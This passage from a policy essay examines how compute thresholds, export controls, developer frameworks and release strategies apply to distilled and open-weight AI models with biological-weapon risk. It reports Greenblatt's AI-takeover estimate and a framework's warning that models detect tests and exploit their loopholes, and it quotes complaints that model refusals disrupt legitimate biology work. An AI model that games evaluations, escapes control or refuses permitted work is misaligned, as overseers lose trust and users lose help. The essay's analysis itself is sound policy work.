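The third row uses a factor of 2 instead of 6 because the teacher's weights do not change while it generates answers. The last three rows add up to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/375 of the teacher's training compute. The main thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, about 31 and 310 times the student's total. Training on the teacher's answers adds only 0.1% to the student's pretraining compute.

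The formula counts tokens but does not measure their quality. Training on a million answers from a leading model takes the same compute as training on a million equally long forum posts, although a student model may learn far more from the answers.

Regulators still have good reasons to use compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an imperfect proxy for capability, but say it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they can also tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result depends on how well the examiners run it.

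### How the EU counts distillation

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for "general-purpose" models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes CBRN among the risks they must assess.

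The student model in the example belongs on the lower level, where the duties concern transparency and copyright rather than weapons. Some small models fall below even that level. One example in the guidelines has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

When a developer works out whether a model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the guidelines treat the parts of distillation differently:

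- The compute that went into any existing weights the student starts from counts.
- The compute for generating training data counts, including answers the developer threw away, unless the data are public.
- The compute that went into training the teacher does not count.

The teacher's compute therefore doesn't count toward the total for a student trained on one of the public collections of reasoning traces. Private data add little to the total. For the example student to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the teacher would have to generate almost 5 trillion tokens of private answers, nearly 500 times as many as in the example.

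Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a law-firm blog, advises that developers of a distilled version must count the compute used to create the original model. That conflicts with the guidelines, which list the training of a "parent" model among the things a developer can leave out. The confusion is understandable because another passage in the guidelines treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A company that distils its own flagship model might therefore have to extend the flagship's risk assessment to the distilled model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

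The rules are looser when an outsider does the distilling. Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example student, that threshold is 10²³ FLOP, and training it on the teacher's answers took 0.3% of that. Fine-tuning the large teacher directly on the same number of tokens would take about 0.15% of its threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high so that most people can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

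The one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could in principle decide that a modification that used little compute had made a model much more dangerous, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This is the Act's best tool against a dangerous distilled model, but a model qualifies only if it is general-purpose and has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small specialist that is excellent at one subject and mediocre at everything else may not meet the second condition.

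Some specialist models would fail the first condition too. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather, even if their training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Biological AI tools that work only with protein or genome sequences would presumably be excluded for the same reason. A chatbot fine-tuned in one field usually keeps enough general ability to meet the condition.

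The Act's rules for general-purpose models also apply only to models supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. They don't cover a person who distils a specialist model at home and never shares it, however capable the model is. Criminal law still applies to anyone who tries to make a weapon with it.

### Open models under the AI Act

Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, and don't charge for it, need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Foreign developers of such models also need not appoint a representative in the EU. All of these developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These exemptions don't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

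The developer of the large teacher in the example would therefore have the full set of duties even if it gave the model away, while whoever made a small open-weight student from it would have almost none. Because the duties for the teacher apply before its release, they are the main way the Act can influence what people later distil from it.

The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and its six original students, have until August 2027 to comply. This year's amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postpones rules for high-risk AI systems, such as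 those built into regulated products, but not for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

An order to restrict access would work well against a closed model. For an open-weight model, the Commission could pressure the developer and hosting sites, but existing copies would keep working.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that tens of models were about to pass the 10²⁵ threshold this year and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. As of April, the Commission had not committed to doing so. Critics reasonably argue that a figure based on the technology of 2023 no longer picks out only the most advanced models, but simply raising it would leave distilled models even further below the line. The Commission can also add benchmarks to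 the criteria. This would do more to bring capable small models under the rules, provided the benchmarks covered hazardous fields as well as general ability.

### California's threshold and New York's deleted clause

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main requirements, including published safety frameworks, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

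The law applies to "frontier models", which are general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change. If someone fine-tunes the large teacher in the example, the new version inherits its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and is still a frontier model. Distilling the teacher into the small student could preserve the same hazardous knowledge, but the student falls far below the threshold because the law has no provision that carries the teacher's compute over to a separate network.

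The law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small group could therefore avoid them whichever method it chose.

New York came closest to regulating distillation directly. The original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at a compute cost above $100 million. The second, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, covered models made by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The definition of distillation included training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs to produce one "with similar capabilities".

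Even this clause would not have covered the small student. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes that a high-end Nvidia processor performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. At that rate, the student's 3.2 × 10²³ operations would take about 180,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, they would cost roughly $540,000, about a ninth of the legal minimum. The clause would have begun to apply at around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training a student with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A narrow specialist might also have fallen outside the clause because its overall capabilities were not similar to its teacher's.

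The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that this version dropped the distillation clause and the cost thresholds, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test. The two laws still differ in places. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

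A rule that names distillation would be hard to apply, though it has the appeal of describing how a small model can become unusually capable. A regulator would need to know where a student model's training data came from, which a developer could easily hide. Even honest developers may not know the source, since the public web contains a lot of AI-generated text. The Commission similarly leaves public synthetic data out of its count because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

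| Law | Main threshold | Treatment of the teacher's compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Guidelines leave it out | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No distillation clause | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Distillation clause removed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

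The New York date comes from the state's own statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

### Federal policy and competition with China

The federal steps of 2026 concern foreign companies copying American models, because they respond to the campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed. According to the Center for a New American Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April. In it, the office found that entities mostly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and previewed measures to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable.

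The other is a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter this kind of distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, but it must still pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature.

Neither step is aimed at someone who distils a specialist from an open-weight model. The bill concerns "unauthorized acquisition" of a model's capabilities by "entities of concern". An open licence gives everyone permission to use a model's weights, so downloading and distilling the model is authorised. The bill could still affect this kind of distillation indirectly if it made open-weight teacher models weaker or delayed their release.

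The government could also discourage domestic use of Chinese open-weight models, for instance by barring them from federal contract work or by supporting American open models as an alternative. These measures would affect which models businesses use, but would not stop a private person from downloading a Chinese one. More American open models could also increase the number of capable teacher models, although their developers might test them more thoroughly before release.

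Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that distilled models released without adequate safeguards could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. But its main argument is about American technological leadership and the flow of AI capabilities to the Chinese military, and its proposed penalties depend on how a company obtained its data, not on how dangerous its model is. A Chinese model that was not distilled from Claude or GPT could be just as hazardous, but its developer would face none of these penalties.

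### What export controls can reach

Export controls let a government require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. They can be very effective against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

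No such order could work for an open-weight model after release, because its developer cannot shut it off. American export rules also generally exempt software and technology that anyone can already obtain, and they give the US government little control over weights that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

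A government can still restrict unpublished weights, access to closed models, and the chips and cloud services that developers need to train large models. The last chance to control a particular model is just before its weights are published, which is partly why some people propose releasing models in stages.

Chip controls affect large teacher models much more than small student models. Training the teacher in the example takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy thousands of advanced processors for months. Training the student on the teacher's answers takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a week's work for one such processor. Controls strict enough to prevent the student's training would have to cover ordinary university laboratories and small businesses. Restricting chips could still delay the next generation of open-weight teachers, but it has no effect on those already published.

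Governments can also target companies. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to it. If they carried on, the government would next stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and finally impose full financial sanctions. Just Security says a listing alone might fail because Chinese companies have trained models through intermediaries and in data centres in Southeast Asia, and some listed technology firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

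The case of Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, supports these doubts. The department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. Seventeen months later, the company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu down.

### Developers' own frameworks

California's law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so how those frameworks treat derived and open models now has some legal weight. Frameworks usually set thresholds by capability, which suits distilled models better than setting them by compute. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a small model that gave novices meaningful help with a known biological threat would cross the same "High" threshold as a large one.

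A developer still has to decide which models to test. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights, and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The provision on distilled models is useful only if someone notices the gain, and a company that assumes a small model is weaker than its teacher in every field may not look hard enough to find an exception. Meta set a good precedent by assessing its open-weight coding model for chemical and biological risk instead of assuming that a model intended for coding was harmless in other fields.

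The choice of baseline matters even more. Reflection compares a model with similar open-weight ones, so by its standard a specialist distilled from a public teacher would seldom add much risk. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the same specialist could cross its "High" threshold. Reflection's approach could overlook the danger of making a capability cheaper and easier to run, while OpenAI's could lead a developer to hold back a model that makes little difference.

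All of these rules apply to a company's own releases. They cannot bind an outsider who distils a published model, so the developer has to anticipate distillation before release. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss partly did this, but it used altered versions of gpt-oss rather than smaller models distilled from it.

A developer can also forbid dangerous uses in the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer can do this without losing the open-source exemption, as long as the safety restrictions are proportionate. Such terms may influence a business with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they offer little protection against someone planning a serious crime.

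## Should highly capable models be released openly?

People disagree about whether the most capable models should be released openly, though few openly call for a ban on all open-weight models. The case for release is weakest when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most benefits of open release, such as low cost and privacy, do not depend on hazardous knowledge, and a developer that misjudges the danger cannot take the weights back.

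### The case for open release

In July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

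The letter's economic argument is that open weights let a university or a start-up use an advanced model without training one or paying a leading company's prices for every task. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and competition pushes prices down. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that open models matter for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten goes further in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, arguing that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the weights are open, because a company can always change the terms of a service.

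These arguments are convincing for most models, but they don't show that the most capable ones must be open. A model can summarise medical records without being able to troubleshoot experiments with dangerous viruses. The letter itself recommends efficient specialised models for most work and frontier-scale models only for the hardest problems.

The letter's security argument is more contentious. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws, and say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The comparison works less well for misuse. Users are safer once they install a version of a web browser that volunteers have fixed, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can keep the old version. The letter's example is defence against hacking, and it does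 not mention biological weapons.

Independent research is a stronger reason for openness, since outsiders can examine a model's internal workings only if they have the weights. Some scientists also want open models because closed ones refuse to help them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company blog post, argues that refusals disrupt legitimate work and quotes one bioengineer on the leading models: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Most open-weight models refuse few biology requests, so they already give these scientists an alternative, but they help anyone else just as readily.

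The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks a leak from a closed company is a greater danger than an open release. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and one person with access could copy it. Open models come out after testing and after similarly capable models have been on sale for some time. This is a good argument for better security at closed companies but a weaker one for open release, because a leak might never happen, while publishing the weights makes them available to everyone. The quality of testing before open releases also varies a great deal.

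According to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, restricting access may also give society less warning and less time to adapt if companies keep using their strongest models internally while everyone else sees weaker ones. But a public service that keeps the weights private would provide much of the same warning, so this argument supports wide access more than it supports publishing weights.

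### The case for restraint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter but published a reply. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He is concerned that developers cannot easily put guardrails on open-weight models, monitor their use or withdraw them.

He also rejects the assumption that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he fears, a sufficiently capable model could help an attacker quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is plausible for a contagious disease, since a vaccine has to reach millions of people and an attacker needs to succeed only once. But an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, so the comparison depends on more than how quickly a model can give advice.

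Because release is permanent, a developer has to judge what people will be able to do with the weights for years afterwards. Within months of DeepSeek's release of its small distilled models, other groups had raised several of the models' mathematics scores through further training. Someone could likewise later get more out of a model's hazardous knowledge than its developer could during testing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that safeguards that rely on coding being hard may not last, because AI agents increasingly do the coding.

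An old open model matters less only once better open models exist, and by then the danger may have grown. A newer closed model with strong safeguards does not make the old one obsolete for a misuser, who may prefer a weaker model that answers.

Developers also lose evidence when people run private copies, because nobody sees what happens on a private machine. A company with a closed service can see failed attempts at misuse and learn from them. *Beyond the Binary* therefore cautions that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. It is still weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, since a major attack would be hard to miss, but failed attempts could have gone unnoticed.

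Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He thinks even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, and the policy would need that cooperation to work. An open-weight developer whose model failed would have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private, so a testing rule could prevent some open releases without a formal ban.

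Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture, where rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competition. The letter's signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and many of the others build products on open weights. The two camps also overlap, since OpenAI joined the letter along with Google days after that story, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

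### Marginal risk

According to the marginal-risk argument for release, publishing a model adds little danger if several capable models are already public and the new one is no better. A misuser would presumably choose the best model available, so withholding the new one would deprive legitimate users and prevent almost no harm. This argument is sound but incomplete.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases a testing rule on the argument. Models that exceed the best closed ones would get the most intensive checks, including outside audits, and those well below that level would get lighter ones. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. An open-weight model a year behind today's best closed models could qualify for light checks and still be more capable than the closed models that received extra safeguards in 2025. The comparison also treats a closed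 model that refuses dangerous requests as if its knowledge were freely available.

The framework also considers a model's added risk minimal if the model only repeats capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". A distilled specialist might fail that condition even if it has no new capabilities, because it runs on much cheaper hardware than its teacher. Comparing test scores alone would not show this difference in cost.

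The small additions to risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about can accumulate quickly. If every developer may release a model that raises the risk by up to 5% over what is already public, 12 successive releases could raise it by about 80% (1.05¹² ≈ 1.8) without anyone breaking the rule. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It adds that even similar models can make one another more dangerous, because someone may combine two with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

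Developers use different baselines, so *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that they state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, objects to the marginal-risk approach on moral grounds, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering the public and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks.

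That objection is stronger against a government than against a single developer. One company cannot remove its rivals' models, so it can reasonably ask what its own release would change. A government can set a rule for all the companies under its authority, so it should also ask how much total risk the rule allows.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the costs and benefits

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to work out numerically whether it would be bad to publish the weights of a model that would definitely give people with basic technical training significant help in making CBRN weapons. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level.

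Greenblatt estimated that such releases would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping models of that level closed and well guarded. Most years would bring no disaster, but a rare one would bring a pandemic. COVID killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open release would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year (30 million × 0.001), so the rest of his estimate must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights were that large.

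He nevertheless thought release at this level was probably better overall, because open weights could reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control and taking over. They could do so by helping outside safety researchers and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

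Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that total by one part in 16,000. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, the reduction would have to be one part in 16, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt acknowledged that he had not fully justified his view that the benefits were large enough.

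He did not campaign for open release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he advised people whose main concern is takeover not to campaign against it. He expected his view to change once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or contribute to research on new biological weapons.

Readers challenged several steps:

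- Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with the historical average for epidemics, which implies about 2.36 million expected deaths a year at today's population. Greenblatt's figure would raise that by about 4%. Grilo did not know whether this was too high or too low, and Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal estimates from expert surveys but believed they were not yet public.
- A commenter under *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest models. They mostly used small ones, including a distilled version of R1 with 8 billion weights. Greenblatt expected researchers to use larger models over time, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain.
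- Another reply noted that real terrorists rarely try to cause as much damage as they could. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the low probabilities he used.

The second objection is the most damaging because it concerns the benefit that decides the question. If researchers mainly need small models, a developer could publish those and withhold the largest. Filtering virology from a small model's training data would also matter less to customers, since those who want the strongest model use the large one anyway. Distillation makes this compromise attractive, provided the developer tests the small model too.

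Later evidence loosely supports the size of Greenblatt's guess about pandemics. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the forecasters' median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was half a percentage point higher in a hypothetical where AI was a large benefit in the laboratory. That increase is in the same range as Greenblatt's figure, although it includes accidents and outbreaks much smaller than COVID.

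### Waiting for a warning

Alexander is also neutral on open weights, but for political reasons. He argues that people resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly after the first one. He thinks someone will probably use an open model for serious hacking before anyone uses one for mass killing, and that governments will then impose restrictions. He also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small.

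He raises the best counterargument himself, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack between those two points. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should provoke a response.

Even if the warning comes in time, governments could restrict only new releases. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, along with any specialists distilled from them. Waiting is therefore a better policy for dangers that governments can stop after they appear than for open weights. A harmful hacking incident might also lead to rules that address hacking but not biology.

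### Staged and filtered release

*Beyond the Binary*, written by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could still be open. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, similar to how medical databases like UK Biobank restrict sensitive records. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without receiving the weights.

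One strength of this plan is that it would replace private judgements with a shared standard. According to the proposal, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 in 2025, while an open-weight DeepSeek model scored higher on general tests around the same time. General scores do not measure weapons risk, but the contrast shows that one company's caution achieves little if others use different thresholds.

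The plan depends on tests that can justify the next stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. For biological AI tools, the more immediate problem is a lack of testing. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers carried out biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases. Verified downloads can also fail, because a single approved user who leaks the files can turn a restricted release into an open one.

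A developer can also publish a filtered model and keep a full version for approved users. Greenblatt guessed that filtering or robust unlearning might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. People with suitable data can undo filtering cheaply, so it is a reason to worry less about a release but doesn't prove that the release is safe. The filtered model also doesn't help scientists who need the missing knowledge.

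| | Filtered open release | Weights for verified researchers | Vetted access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders study the weights? | Yes | Only if approved | No |
| Can users keep data on their own machines? | Yes | Only if approved | No |
| Does it help scientists in the hazardous field? | Little | Yes, if approved | Yes, if approved |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Not after a leak | Yes |

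### Vetted access and GPT-Rosalind

Vetted access means a developer keeps a capable model on its own servers and allows only approved users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes one example, a model for biology and drug discovery. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, but since September eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply.

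According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, applicants for access to the model must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in secure environments. A subscription alone does not give access. In a test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of the model's ten answers ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts on a prediction task. Counting only the best answer favours the model, since a scientist may not know which of the ten is best, but the result suggests that approved users get something valuable.

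This arrangement addresses the complaint about refusals better than open release does, because OpenAI can give a vaccine laboratory help that it would deny to an anonymous user. It does less for competition and privacy. OpenAI chooses the users and sets the price, users' data pass through its service, and nobody outside the company can examine the weights. A small laboratory without compliance staff may struggle to qualify. Checks on an organisation also cannot rule out misuse by one of its employees, although monitoring makes misuse riskier for them.

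Vetted access also works only if people who are turned away can't get the same capability elsewhere. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. The agents reproduced selected functions of some tools, but none clearly reproduced the most complex one. The study concludes that withholding a tool's code does not by itself secure control over its capabilities.

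The result weakens the case for relying on vetted access to simpler biological tools, particularly if their developers publish detailed descriptions. It does not show that anyone could rebuild a whole tool, and the researchers gave the agents training data that an outsider might have to find. It also provides little evidence about GPT-Rosalind, a much larger kind of model that cannot be rebuilt in the same way. Someone refused access to GPT-Rosalind is more likely to turn to an open-weight language model, so vetted access protects less as those models improve.

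If agents can write the code, the data become more important. Jaime Yassif of NTI supports controlling access to some data about human pathogens as one of several layers of defence. Righetti and colleagues also want governments to secure especially sensitive new datasets. Such controls can work only for data that are not already public.

### Defences that do not depend on the model

Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders and customers. This screening applies whether the customer used a closed model, a distilled specialist or a textbook, so it still works after a model's safeguards have failed. Righetti and colleagues recommend making screening mandatory because coding agents can get around digital safeguards more easily than controls on physical supplies. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan US bill to require it.

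Greenblatt thought much better screening, with serious customer checks, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. He did not expect it to be enough once AI could contribute to advanced weapons research. How well screening works also depends on its coverage and software, and SecureBio's tests suggest that some AI agents can already find weaknesses in screening. Suppliers therefore have to keep improving their checks as models improve.

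Public-health preparedness limits the damage after prevention fails. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a plan for using AI to strengthen it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers selected developers and public bodies access to GPT-Rosalind for work on early detection, diagnostics and treatments. One partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is trying to develop vaccines against epidemic threats faster.

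These measures are worth paying for even if AI-assisted attacks never happen, because they also help against natural outbreaks. Grilo's historical average is 2.36 million deaths a year. Preventing 5% of them would save about 118,000 lives annually, slightly more than Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths from open release. Society could make these preparations without releasing the models, so their benefits don't make release harmless.

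Preparedness cannot replace caution before release, because it takes years to build and a developer can publish a model in an afternoon. It also cannot prevent the first infections. DNA screening and vaccines offer little protection against chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so defenses against those have to rely on controls on materials and equipment.
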